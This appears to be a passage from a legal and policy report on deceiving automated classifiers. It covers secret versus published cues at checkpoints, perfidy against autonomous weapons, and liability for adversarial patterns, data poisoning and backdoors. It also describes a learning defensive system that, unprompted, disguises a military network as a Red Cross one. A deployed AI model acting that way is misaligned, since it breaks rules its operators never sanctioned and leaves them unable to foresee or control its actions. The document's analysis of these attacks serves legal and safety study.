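An opponent who captures a machine may not need to build a substitute model, because the machine's computer contains the real one. Engineers can encrypt the model, but the computer has to decrypt it to use it. Older weapons also gave away their criteria when they were captured. In July 1944, a German night fighter landed in England by mistake. British engineers found that it carried a receiver for homing in on the radar that warned British bombers of attacks from behind, and the Royal Air Force stopped using that radar. Criteria probably stay secret longer in a robot sentry behind a fence than in a drone built to fly into enemy territory.

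The deployer can respond by changing the rule. Suppose attackers need 20 days to learn it and the deployer changes it every 30. The rule is secret two-thirds of the time, but a patient attacker will wait to attack until the last ten days. To prevent this, the deployer has to change the rule before attackers can learn it, and each new rule has to identify ambulances about as well as the last.

Frequent changes also confuse honest people, like the ambulance crews in the earlier example who kept flying flags after the sentry had switched to beacons. If some sentries in a fleet still run the old software, as some companies still used old SCHUFA scores, an attacker can look for one of those sentries.

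### Why an adversary and an applicant need different treatment

How long a secret lasts matters less if keeping it harms the deployer from the start. In the earlier result of Ahmadi and colleagues, a deployer can make fewer mistakes by revealing a random draw. That result depends on separating two roles. An adversary decides who arrives next and wants the deployer to make mistakes. The person who arrives only wants to be accepted, and changes his appearance if that helps.

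Their main example can be translated to the camp gate. There are ten badges. Ambulances arrive without a badge and can put on any of the ten. Each hostile vehicle arrives wearing one badge, which it can take off but not exchange. The deployer is considering ten rules, each of which accepts a different badge and nothing else.

If the deployer announces its rule before the adversary chooses a vehicle, the adversary can always cause a mistake:

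- If the rule accepts vehicles without badges, he sends a hostile vehicle, which takes its badge off.
- If it accepts only certain badges, he sends a hostile vehicle already wearing one of them.
- If it accepts nothing, he sends an ambulance.

At most one of the ten rules would have misjudged any given vehicle, so the best rule, used throughout, would have been wrong no more than a tenth of the time. But a deployer who learns without randomness can't find that rule in time, because the adversary always responds to the rule the deployer is currently using.

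Randomness helps, but the amount depends on who sees the result of the draw, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Share of vehicles misjudged in the worst case |
|---|---|
| The adversary knows the rule before choosing a vehicle | 100% |
| The deployer draws after the vehicle has chosen its appearance | At least 50% |
| The deployer draws after the adversary has chosen the vehicle, and tells the vehicle the result | 10% |

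In the second arrangement, the adversary knows the odds but not the result. If any appearance has at least an even chance of acceptance, he sends a hostile vehicle that can show it. Otherwise he sends an ambulance, which will probably choose the wrong badge. The third arrangement works like the earlier example where the sentry announced a randomly drawn cue. Ambulances always pass, and a hostile vehicle passes one time in ten.

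If the deployer hides the draw from the adversary, he can't choose the vehicle most likely to cause a mistake. The deployer gains nothing by also hiding it from the ambulance crew, because it wants the crew to pass. Ahmadi and colleagues describe the deployer as "colluding" with the people it judges, against the adversary who selects them.

The third arrangement is safe only because hostile vehicles can't exchange badges at the gate. A similar limit is plausible in lending, where many applicants deserve approval, the lender profits from approving them, and someone who can't repay usually can't build a long repayment record overnight. In war, the commander who chooses the truck also chooses its disguise, and his gain is the deployer's loss. If he can carry all ten badges and learn the draw in time, revealing the draw helps him as much as it helps a medic.

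A lender can also learn in ways that a sentry can't. One of the methods in the paper occasionally accepts everyone, so that nobody has a reason to change anything and the deployer sees people as they really are. With a million applicants and 10,000 candidate rules, it would do this about 21,000 times. A bank might tolerate approving 2 percent of applications this way, but a camp can't occasionally let in every vehicle, because one might carry a bomb.

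Disclosure has this benefit only if it comes before people respond. Germany's Federal Court of Justice requires it later than that for credit scores. On 21 October 2026 the court overturned four judgments against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to a court in Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) explains that people can demand details of the weighting only after a score has had a real effect on a contract. The court made this effect easier to prove, because courts will presume that the score was the reason if a company refuses a contract soon after receiving it.

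Hubrig objects that this turns a right to information into a way to limit damage afterwards. A borrower can at least use an explanation in her next application, but an ambulance crew that a sentry has fired on may not survive to use one.

### Which cues to hide and which to publish

The camp gate receives both protected visitors and attackers, so a reasonable compromise between full secrecy and full disclosure is to publish the cues that mark the protected and hide those that mark an attacker. The army would tell everyone which markings, codes and movements the sentry recognises as medical, and where vehicles must stop. It would not reveal which vehicles soldiers will search or the signs of a bomb, such as a vehicle that sits low on its springs.

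Suppose 990 ambulances and 10 attackers arrive, all showing the published markings. As in the earlier example, 60 percent of trucks full of explosives sit low, but only 5 percent of ambulances do. While this cue is secret, the deployer can use it to select 6 attackers and about 50 ambulances for a search. If attackers learn about it and fit stiffer springs, it may identify only one attacker in twenty. The deployer then loses most of the cue's benefit, but the ambulances are no worse off than before. A secret medical marking, by contrast, endangers ambulance crews from the first day.

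A hidden cue should therefore lead only to a search. If it could override the published markings and make the sentry fire, a crew that had followed every instruction might die because its ambulance was overloaded. Some published and hidden cues also overlap. Driving slowly may be part of the published procedure for ambulances, but an unusually slow approach may also suggest a heavy load. The army would have to publish a speed that real crews can keep to and make sure no secret rule treats it as suspicious.

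This division between secret and public cues is an inference from the theory. Ahmadi and colleagues studied hidden and revealed random choices, not permanent lists of cues, and they did not study weapons. Card companies and lenders do something similar when they hide their fraud checks but tell borrowers which features count. This shows that the division is practical in finance, but not that it would work against an army.

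Checkpoints could supply better evidence of how long a secret lasts. Soldiers could introduce a hidden cue and record each week what share of smugglers or attackers it picks out. They would also have to search a random sample of the vehicles it didn't flag to estimate how many it missed. If the share fell from 60 percent to 5 percent within two weeks, hiding the cue would be of little use. Nobody has published a record like this for the repainted Russian trucks.

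To test whether publishing protective cues helps, the authorities could announce them at a randomly chosen half of the checkpoints. They could then compare the two halves on how often soldiers wrongly stopped ambulances and how often attackers got through with copied markings. They should run the test only where a mistake would cause a delay rather than a death. If many more attackers got through where the cues were published, and soldiers there wrongly stopped almost as many ambulances, the case for publishing would be much weaker.

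## Can a machine be the victim of perfidy?

Once an army publishes the cues that protect medical vehicles, an enemy can copy them to deceive a machine. Attackers who use a fake ambulance to get past human guards and kill them commit perfidy. Lawyers disagree about whether the same attack is perfidy when the only guard is an automated sentry.

White, Kwik and Velenczei's Lieber Institute article of June 2026 raises this question using the convoy described earlier. One automated system classifies the unmanned vehicles as medical, partly because of their transponder codes, and a second holds its fire. No person decides to trust the attackers, but the drones they release cause casualties among the defenders.

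The casualties meet Article 37's requirement of death, injury or capture. The dispute is about whether the attackers must also have deceived a human.

### The narrow reading

Under Article 37, an attacker commits perfidy only if he invites an adversary's "confidence" and leads him "to believe" that the law's protection applies. On the narrow reading, a machine has no confidence or beliefs, so nobody can betray it. Kwik preferred this reading in preliminary remarks in his 2024 article on countermeasures, writing that machines "cannot be fooled into anything" because they only execute their programming.

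Price (2020), a US Marine Corps lawyer, makes the fullest case for this reading in *Perfidy in Cyberspace*. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, he argues, and nobody can kill or injure a computer. American law on military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both require the attacker to have invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". Price adds that a program that accepts a false signal checks whether certain conditions hold and responds as its designers specified, without making a judgement about legal protection.

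Price accepts that the person killed need not be the person deceived. This weakens the point about killing. If a false email persuades a commander to send a unit to accept a surrender, and the enemy ambushes the unit, that is perfidy even if the soldiers never knew about the email. An "adversary" can also be an entire armed force. Kwik's 2024 article mentions that the machine could be treated as an extension of the deployer's will, so that fooling the machine would count as fooling the deployer.

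Price also argues from the purpose of the ban, which is to preserve enough trust between enemies for them to surrender, negotiate and spare protected people. In his view, a ban on deceiving computers would only help armies trust their own equipment. He compares deceiving a computer to using an enemy's password, which the law allows because each side has to guard its own passwords.

This comparison suits a code that identifies the deployer's own trucks, but not a medical code. An army can keep a password secret and change it every day, but a medical signal has to be public and stable so that the other side's ambulances can use it. Price says much the same about flags and emblems, which do not work if armies hide them or keep changing them.

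Private companies own and operate more than 90 percent of computer networks, so malware hidden there nearly always looks civilian. A ban on deceiving computers about civilian status would therefore rule out most hidden malware, and Price expects that states would ignore it. This practical objection is weaker on a road, where soldiers can hide a truck under a net without making it look like an ambulance.

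Velenczei's *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) retells a scenario by Bill Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer who wrote *AI Warfare and the Law*. An army programs a weapon to hold its fire for a white flag, and an enemy shows one to attack. The enemy has invited confidence, but it is unclear whether a weapon that follows a program can believe anything. Velenczei concludes that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the sense of Article 37 is "highly limited, if not impossible". She cites research that found AI systems close to some aspects of believing, such as forming an expectation from a recurring pattern, but still unable to form beliefs. She also warns that the law might therefore fail to cover tactics that exploit a machine's poor grasp of context.

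### The functional reading

By June 2026, both Kwik and Velenczei had changed their positions. With White, they argue that a machine relies on a protective signal if the signal causes it to act as the law requires. On this functional reading, the weapons system in the convoy case counts as relying because the medical classification stopped it from firing when it would otherwise have been free to, whatever happened inside the machine. They treat the machine as standing in for the people who would otherwise have made the decision. Their article cites Kwik's earlier one for the gap that the narrow reading leaves, but does not discuss why he changed his mind.

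The offence is still narrow under the functional reading. The attackers must imitate a protected cue, tailor the imitation to how the enemy's system recognises such cues, make the system hold back, and use that restraint to harm people. The designers or operators must also have intended the betrayal. The functional reading therefore still requires human bad faith on the attacker's side, even though no human on the defender's side needs to have believed the cue.

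An earlier group of experts divided along similar lines over a case about pacemakers. They were writing the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations. In Price's version, an enemy sends malware to the pacemakers of defence officials who are lawful targets, and the devices accept it as an update from the manufacturer. Most of the experts thought such an attack was perfidy, while a minority thought that confidence "presupposes human involvement".

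Price sides with the minority, but he admits small changes to the case make his position look arbitrary. If the official has to tap "accept" on a phone, the attack is perfidy on either reading. It is no longer perfidy on the narrow reading if the malware first switches the pacemaker to automatic updates, although the malware and the death are the same. He replies that the law often draws arbitrary lines, and that the core of the offence is deceiving a person, not killing a lawful target.

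That reply is harder to accept at the camp gate. Suppose a fighter raises his hands, the sentry holds its fire, and he throws a grenade at the soldiers behind it. The fighter has committed perfidy if a soldier watching a screen decided to spare him, but under the narrow reading he has not if the sentry spared him without involving anyone. Either way, the survivors will be slower to trust the next man who raises his hands, and according to Price, the purpose of the ban is to prevent that loss of trust.

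### The compliance paradox

White, Kwik and Velenczei's main practical argument is that a gap in the law would punish armies for building law-abiding machines. Suppose a successful fake ambulance is worth 100 to an attacker and costs 5, and the sentry spares a share h of the vehicles that show medical signals. The attacker's expected profit is

100h − 5

An army that respects every medical signal has h = 1, which gives the attacker a profit of 95. If the army can't tell real signals from copies, it can make faking unprofitable only by cutting h to 0.05, which means firing on 95 percent of real ambulances. A legal ban instead adds to the attacker's losses. If he would lose more than 95 on average through punishment and lost trust, he has no reason to fake the signals, even though the sentry still spares every ambulance.

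The law already forbids an army to attack real ambulances, so it can't lawfully choose a low h. But designers can lower h without announcing it, for example by giving medical codes less weight in a classifier. Price also accepts that armies whose enemies may exploit a machine's restraint might relax the machine's standards, or give up machines that distinguish civilians from soldiers better than people do.

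White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that machines also make the problem larger. Human perfidy is limited by the number of people willing to take part, but an army can copy a trick that works on one enemy system to its whole fleet. They discuss Boothby's observation that machines feel no fear or empathy, which might make them harder to manipulate than people, but answer that an opponent exploits a machine's consistency, not its emotions. If a sentry applies a rule the same way every time, an opponent can work out the rule more easily by probing.

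Even if the ban on perfidy doesn't cover deceiving machines, copying some medical signals would still be illegal. A separate rule bans the misuse of emblems, whether or not the trick works. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese conclude that it probably doesn't matter under this rule whether the misuse deceives a person or a machine. If the convoy's transponder codes are recognised signals, copying them is illegal even on the narrow reading of perfidy.

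Civilians don't carry a protective emblem, and a surrendering soldier may have only his raised hands. Price himself says the ban on perfidy has to cover such cases because the emblem rules do not. The narrow reading removes that protection whenever a machine makes the decision.

### Noise that a model reads as "medical"

An attacker may not need to copy any real signal. White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a system that broadcasts seemingly random noise, which the enemy's model classifies as a medical convoy. On the narrow reading this is not perfidy, because no person is led to believe anything. The emblem rule doesn't clearly apply either, because no one has displayed an emblem. They would treat the noise like a false red cross if the attacker designed it to cause that misclassification and then exploited the error.

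Their reading is weaker here than in the convoy case. No real ambulance broadcasts the noise, so the deployer could retrain the model to ignore it without endangering ambulances. When attackers copy a genuine medical code, ignoring the code would expose the crews who depend on it. The noise does similar damage only if the deployer can't find the cause and stops trusting the model's "medical" label altogether.

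Price suggests dealing with such patterns by extending the emblem rule to images that someone intends a machine to read as an emblem. His example is a sticker that an autonomous weapon interprets as a red cross but that people cannot see. The extended rule would cover the sticker, but not a pattern that makes a model label a soldier "civilian".

### An opponent who doesn't know the label

Soldiers may find that a printed pattern stops drones from attacking them, but not know why. The drone's model might be labelling them "tree", "civilian" or "Red Cross staff". If the label is "tree", the pattern is ordinary camouflage. *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) similarly considers an underwater drone built to look like a fish closer to camouflage than to perfidy. The disguise keeps the enemy from noticing the weapon, without making it look legally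 protected.

If the machine labels the soldiers "civilian", it doesn't attack them because it has classified them as protected, but they may not have intended this. Kwik notes that an opponent often can't see the output of a system he does not control. He thinks it is easier to establish an intent to abuse the law when someone deliberately triggers a protected label than when someone only wants to avoid the label "soldier". Both readings require intent, so a soldier who didn't know how the machine would classify him would probably not have committed perfidy under either.

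This gives designers a reason not to find out how their patterns work. A team that develops patterns on a substitute model can usually see the labels the model assigns. If 70 of its 100 successful patterns work by producing the label "civilian", the team can hardly claim it expected them to act as camouflage. If it never recorded the labels, a court would have to decide whether ignoring an obvious risk is enough. White, Kwik and Velenczei leave open what standard of recklessness or foreseeability should apply.

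### A person who approves the machine's advice

If a soldier has to approve the sentry's decision, the two readings usually lead to the same conclusion. Even in 2024, Kwik thought perfidy was easier to argue when an operator cancels a strike because he believes the target is protected. Velenczei drew the same distinction for remotely operated systems. In the convoy case, one soldier between the two machines who read "medical" and held fire would be enough for perfidy.

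Deceiving a soldier is perfidy only if he believes that the attackers are legally protected. If a pattern makes them disappear from his screen, he holds his fire because he thinks nothing is there. The attackers have then used camouflage, even though they have deceived a person.

It is odd for a finding of perfidy to depend on whether the defender used a soldier or a machine. Someone driving a fake ambulance can't tell whether the camera at the gate feeds a soldier's screen or an automatic barrier. His plan and the cues he copies are the same either way. The functional reading gives the same answer in both cases.

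### A tactic that a machine found by itself

Kwik and Wiese's Lieber Institute article describes software that defends a military network and learns by trial and error. Its operators reward it for reducing successful attacks. It may learn from past data that attackers hit Red Cross systems less often, or from online text that the Red Cross has legal protection. If it can create decoys, it may then disguise the military network as a Red Cross one, although nobody told it to or foresaw that it would.

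This is not perfidy under either reading. The operators did not intend to betray anyone, and a purely defensive disguise may never lead to a death, injury or capture. But Kwik and Wiese conclude that the disguise breaches the emblem rule, which requires neither intent nor a result. If the software imitated a civilian network instead, the disguise would seem lawful as long as it remained purely defensive. They suggest training such software with limits on which signs, domains and addresses it may imitate.

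Operators who discover the disguise and leave it running can no longer say they did not know about it. If they then use it in an attack that kills someone, the functional reading could apply. An army could still claim that the system learned the tactic by accident, and White, Kwik and Velenczei expect that checking such a claim would require access to the system and its design history.

### What would settle the matter

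The view of most of the Tallinn experts is not binding. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* describes its contents as the experts' opinions, not those of governments. Price acknowledges their view could become law if enough states followed it out of a sense of legal obligation, but in 2020 he thought states had used cyber operations in war too little to have formed such a custom.

States can speed this up by saying what they think the law is. Many have already done so for cyber operations, and the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict for AI-Enabled Cyber Operations* (2025) reports that their views have partly converged, though gaps remain. A government could decide on its own to state in its military manual whether "confidence" includes an automated system's response. Similar wording in many manuals would be good evidence of a shared view.

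A court ruling might not settle whether a machine can be deceived. Judges at the International Criminal Court would have to interpret the phrase "one or more persons", and the court's statute requires them to read crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. A prosecutor would therefore look for a soldier who saw the word "medical" and believed it. If there was one, the judges could convict without deciding the question about machines.

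The functional reading could be right about what Article 37 requires of states, even if the court could not convict an individual on the same facts. The reading is most convincing when attackers copy a public signal that real medics or surrendering soldiers need. A new treaty could adopt it explicitly by covering deception of a person "or of a system acting for a party to the conflict". To win over states that share Price's concern about malware, the treaty could apply only to imitation of protected status and exclude code that merely hides among civilian data.

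## Who answers for the harm a deceived machine does?

The ban on perfidy concerns opponents who exploit a machine's restraint. An opponent can also use a false cue to make a machine fire on the wrong people. Each side can then blame the other, because the opponent supplied the cue but the deployer owned the machine and switched it on.

Kwik invented a case of this kind for his Lieber Institute article. An army called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. One Friday, the guns shoot dozens of people on their way home from the market. All the victims are carrying turtle figurines that a vendor handed out that morning. After a media outcry, Alpha withdraws the guns. Weeks later, its investigators find that the enemy, Beta, had smuggled the figurines into town and had printed them with a pattern that made the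 guns classify them as rifles, like the turtle in the real experiment of 2017.

### When the opponent becomes the attacker

Lawyers need to know which side carried out the attack, because the strictest duties to protect civilians fall on the attacker. An attacker must check that the target is lawful and take all feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians. It must also call off the attack if it expects civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. If Alpha and Beta each think the other is the attacker, both might fail to take these precautions.

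Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence. Handing out figurines or sending computer code isn't violent in itself, but since the spread of cyberattacks many lawyers have judged whether an act is violent by its effects. Kwik applies this approach to deceived machines and distinguishes five strategies by what the opponent is trying to achieve.

| Strategy | What the opponent wants | Is the opponent the attacker? |
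|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The machine fires on the deployer's own forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The machine fires on civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The machine wastes its fire on anything except the opponent's forces | Yes, if he could reasonably foresee the harm |
| False negative | The machine spares the opponent's forces | No, though some might say yes if it seriously weakens the deployer's military operations |
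| Random drop | The machine makes more errors of any kind | Yes, if he could reasonably foresee the harm |

The figurines are an example of a civilian false positive. Beta handed them out because it wanted Alpha's guns to kill villagers and make Alpha look brutal. This was itself an attack on civilians, which Beta carried out through Alpha's guns. Kwik concludes that Beta broke the ban on attacking civilians and that those responsible might be guilty of a war crime.

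The test also matters when the opponent has a lawful target. Suppose Beta finds a pattern that will make one of Alpha's tanks shell Alpha's own command post, which stands beside a block of flats. As the attacker, Beta has to estimate how many residents the shells would kill and weigh those deaths against the military gain from hitting the post. It may have to wait until most of the residents are out. If the pattern counted only as a countermeasure, Beta would still have to take constant care to spare civilians, but it would not have to make that comparison.

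Kwik's two entries that depend on foreseeability are the most open to dispute. The *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding 2020 statement by legal experts, holds a hacker responsible if he chooses the weapon's targets, or if he intends it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If he only foresees that his interference will make the weapon indiscriminate, the manual suggests that the deployer remains the attacker. Similarly, in Boothby's view, a defender who turns violence away from its intended target without using the weapon as his own (a "parry") doesn't become an attacker.

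Kwik goes further because people often can't see an adversarial pattern, so even a careful deployer may not notice one until the weapon fires. That leaves only the opponent able to protect nearby civilians. Under Kwik's test, an opponent who makes a drone detect tanks where there are none has to consider where its missiles will land. This may take little thought in an empty desert, but in a city he can expect some of them to hit civilians.

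This reasoning is harder to apply to ordinary decoys. An inflatable tank in a city street also draws fire towards civilians, and the person who put it there can foresee this. Kwik accepts that a bomb that misses because of enemy misdirection is still an attack by the side that dropped it. He could answer that a pilot might recognise a dummy but could not see a pattern that only a model responds to. But a good decoy may be just as hard to detect, and if foreseeable harm alone made the person who placed it an attacker, the law would treat an old and lawful kind of ruse much more strictly than it does now.

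Time also affects what an opponent can foresee. If he poisons a weapon's training data to make it fire more readily, but the deployer won't use the weapon until next month, he can't know where it will be or who will be nearby. Kwik thinks it would be unreasonable to expect him to weigh the civilian harm, although he may still have breached his duty of care. A backdoor is more likely to count as an attack, because the opponent chooses when to show the trigger and can see who is nearby.

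The test is hard to apply to some systems. In a drone swarm without a central controller, false messages from a few intruders can spread in ways neither side could predict. An opponent can also corrupt a program that advises a human commander. Because the commander makes the decision, lawyers have to ask whether it was reasonable to trust the advice and whether the opponent could have expected the commander to trust it.

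### Civilians who aren't there

A false negative usually makes a machine less violent, so Kwik hesitates to call it an attack. On a broader view, an act can be an attack if it badly damages the other side's military capacity, and blinding every sentry on a front line might do so. The choice between these views makes little practical difference to civilians, because a machine that doesn't fire puts few of them at risk.

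But an opponent can produce the same restraint by making the machine detect civilians who aren't there. Suppose a drone cancels a strike on a military compound because a pattern makes it detect dozens of civilians on the roof. Human shielding, which the law forbids, means using protected people to deter an attack. Kwik doubts that the pattern counts as shielding, because the ban exists to protect civilians from danger and the pattern endangers none. He compares it to spreading a rumour that families live next to an arms depot, but adds that lawyers could reasonably argue for either position.

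The best argument on the other side is similar to the argument against fake ambulances. If half the crowds that Alpha's drones detect on rooftops turn out to be false, Alpha's commanders will start to ignore the drones' reports, and real civilians on a roof will be in more danger. This would be a reason for a new rule about imaginary civilians, but it doesn't show that the existing ban on using real people already covers them.

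### What the deployer still owes

Alpha remains responsible even though Beta is guilty. Under the law of war, one side's breach never releases the other from its duties to civilians. Kwik compares this to human shielding, where an attacker still may not carry out an attack that would kill too many civilians, even though the other side is to blame for putting them there.

Alpha's duties begin before it deploys the guns. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, and Kwik thinks the review should consider their resistance to interference. Articles 57 and 58 require constant care to spare civilians and precautions to protect them from the dangers of military operations. Kwik takes this to mean Alpha must keep monitoring the guns and intervene if they become unexpectedly dangerous. A commander may normally rely on a successful review, but not if there are signs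 in the field that an enemy has compromised the weapon.

The deployer answers only for interference that it could have foreseen and identified. An army has probably failed in its duties if it trains a weapon on unchecked pictures from the internet and someone has poisoned them. It probably hasn't failed if it took every reasonable step to secure its data and still missed a very well-hidden backdoor.

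In the market case, this standard may excuse Alpha for missing the particular pattern on the figurines. Alpha has less excuse for having no protection against such patterns, since researchers have published them for years. It could, for example, have required the guns to detect a hostile act as well as a rifle before firing. Once the guns have killed villagers, Alpha also has to act before it knows why. If it had left them running during a weeks-long investigation, it could not have called deaths on a second Friday unforeseeable.

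### Proving what the opponent intended

A test based on what the opponent wanted or expected is hard to apply afterward. Boothby, whose own distinctions also depend on intent, concedes that intent is likely to be hard to establish. Beta could say that it printed the turtles as toys, or that it meant the pattern to confuse the guns without making them fire. It could also collect the figurines before anyone examined them.

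Kwik replies that criminal courts regularly infer a person's state of mind from evidence, and that the design of the deception can be that evidence. Someone who builds a backdoor that makes a weapon fire at a chosen moment almost certainly wanted the result. Investigators could test the figurines by showing them to a copy of Alpha's model. If the model labelled nearly every one "rifle" from every angle, it would be very hard to believe that this was an accident. The test depends on Alpha keeping a copy of the software and records of what the guns detected, because usually only the deployer can examine the machine. Alpha also has an interest in blaming Beta, so others may want to check its findings.

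Kwik admits that the evidence will often be missing or classified. He says the test is mainly for soldiers who want to obey the law and need to know their duties before they act. That is a fair defence of the test as guidance, but it offers little to the families of the dead. His standard of reasonable foreseeability may help them more, since a court could decide what anyone in Beta's position should have expected without establishing what Beta's officers thought.

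### Stop signs and American computer-crime law

Civilian courts face a similar question when someone tricks a machine without breaking into it. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers almost any computer with a link to interstate commerce. One provision punishes anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages such a computer without authorisation.

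Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, test the law on an imaginary case. An engineer at a driverless car company discovers how to alter a stop sign so that cars read it as a speed limit sign. The company's founder takes his own cars off the road and alters stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars drives past an altered sign without stopping and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

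A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted information from the sign to the car. Courts have read the law broadly when public safety was at risk. In *United States v. Mitra*, where the defendant had jammed a police and emergency dispatch system, the court accepted a radio signal as a transmission. If the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software, the law would almost certainly apply.

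The founder could reply that he bypassed no security and that the car's camera looked at signs, as its makers designed it to. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it register him as the winner. The court refused to treat this as a computer crime because he hadn't bypassed any security measure.

Calo and colleagues conclude that the answer is unclear, and they see dangers in stretching the law to cover the founder. They compare him with a shoplifter whose make-up leads a face recognition camera to mistake her for someone else. Both gave false information to a machine, and their acts look much alike under this law. A ruling against the founder might therefore also threaten people who wear such make-up to protect their privacy. The law also punishes attempts, so someone who alters a sign might, oddly, count as having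 attempted to attack every car that passes, including those with human drivers.

Later developments have reduced some of these risks but have not settled the stop sign case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not break the law by misusing a database he was entitled to search. The decision concerned unauthorised access to information, while the case against the founder would rest on damage. Calo and colleagues also worried that the law would deter researchers from testing real systems, because it has no exception for research. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

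The founder could still be prosecuted under ordinary laws against damaging road signs, which apply whether the victim is a person or a machine. The uncertainty matters more when the deceiver uses only things he has a right to alter, such as a poster in his own window.

American computer-crime law also doesn't hold companies liable for designing vulnerable products. Calo and colleagues suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which already acts against companies with poor data security, could treat a failure to resist known tricks as a separate unfair practice. Carmakers would then have a reason to prepare for altered signs, and nobody would have to decide whether altering one counts as hacking.

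### False orders that mislead trading programs

A law can punish someone for deceiving a machine without requiring proof of what the machine believes, as in financial markets. Most commodity trading is now between computer programs. These programs treat other traders' orders as a cue to real supply and demand, and an opponent can fake that cue by placing orders he doesn't intend to carry out.

Suppose oil is trading at $100 a barrel. A trader offers to sell 1,000 barrels at $100.02 and at the same time places orders to buy 50,000 at slightly below $100. Trading programs treat the large orders as a sign of strong demand and raise their bids, and one buys his 1,000 barrels. He cancels the large orders, then reverses the trick to buy 1,000 barrels at $99.98. He makes $40, and a program that repeats this 1,000 times makes $40,000.

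Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010, as part of its reforms after the financial crisis. According to Justia's *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the statute defines spoofing as placing a bid or offer that the trader intends to cancel before anyone fills it, which is narrower than the sense used so far in this report. Michael Coscia, a high-frequency trader from New Jersey, was one of the first people tried under the statute. He had commissioned a program that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other, then cancelled the large orders once they had moved the price.

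Coscia testified that he had broken no market rules. According to Cleary Gottlieb (2017), he pointed out that other traders had filled many of the suspect orders and that high-frequency traders often cancel orders. The jury convicted him on six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. He argued on appeal that the ban was unconstitutionally vague, but the Seventh Circuit rejected this argument in 2017 (Davis Polk, *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*).

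Intent was easier to prove here than it would be on a battlefield, because Coscia had to explain his plan to a programmer. Willkie's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017) notes that the appeal court relied heavily on testimony from the programmer, who said Coscia had wanted the program to act "like a decoy" and to "pump the market". This supports Kwik's point that the design of a deception can reveal its purpose.

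The definition of spoofing also avoids the dispute over whether anyone can betray a machine. It depends on the trader's intent when he placed the order, so a prosecutor doesn't have to show that a person believed the order was genuine. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for roads, banning anyone from altering a traffic sign with intent to make a vehicle misread it. That rule would cover the founder in Calo and colleagues' paper but not the woman who wears make-up for privacy.

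### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that judges whether people are creditworthy, to make those systems hard to deceive. Article 15 of the Act says the systems must resist outsiders who try to change their use, results or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

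Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that Article 15 separates accidents from attacks. Its fourth paragraph requires robustness against errors and faults, and its fifth requires cybersecurity against deliberate interference. They criticise the article for leaving important terms undefined. For example, a system must perform "consistently" throughout its "lifecycle", but the Act doesn't define either word. The duty also applies to a whole system, while most research measures the robustness of a single model. A lender might therefore be able to count a second check on an applicant's income towards its system's resilience, even if the model is easy to fool.

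The article fits adversarial examples better than copied cues. A borrower who adds invisible marks to a scanned payslip so that a program misreads the salary is clearly exploiting a vulnerability. It is less clear that the software has a vulnerability if he forges the payslip and the program reads it perfectly.

As of December 2026, Article 15 doesn't yet bind anyone. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit-scoring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that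 the EU's standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

Even then, Article 15 will not directly cover the machines in this section's main examples. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows. It also leaves cars and some other products mostly to their own safety laws. According to the recitals of the 2026 amendment, on EUR-Lex, those laws are expected to adopt matching requirements "in due course", with no date given.

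### Dividing the burden

The table compares what each side is responsible for under these four rules alone. Other laws, such as those on vandalism or negligence, may add to these responsibilities.

| Rule | The deceiver | The deployer or maker |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war, on Kwik's test | Answers for harm he intended or could reasonably foresee | Must review, monitor and if necessary withdraw the weapon |
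| US computer-crime law | May be guilty, but the law is unclear | No liability for a vulnerable design |
| US ban on market spoofing | Guilty if he meant to cancel the orders | No duty to make trading programs harder to fool |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | No penalty | Must make high-risk systems resilient, from December 2027 at the earliest |

Putting the whole burden on the deceiver works best when the authorities can find him. A futures exchange records who placed every order, so regulators can trace a spoofer even if his victims never noticed him. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign at night may never be caught, and probably couldn't pay for the crash if he were.

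Suppose altered road signs cause crashes that cost victims $2 million a year, and a carmaker could prevent $1.5 million of those losses by spending $500,000 a year on checking signs against a map. If only the vandals are liable, the carmaker saves nothing by paying for the checks. If the carmaker has to compensate the victims, the checks save it $1 million a year after their cost. But if the vandals face no penalty, they have less reason to stop, and the carmaker may have to keep paying for new defences.

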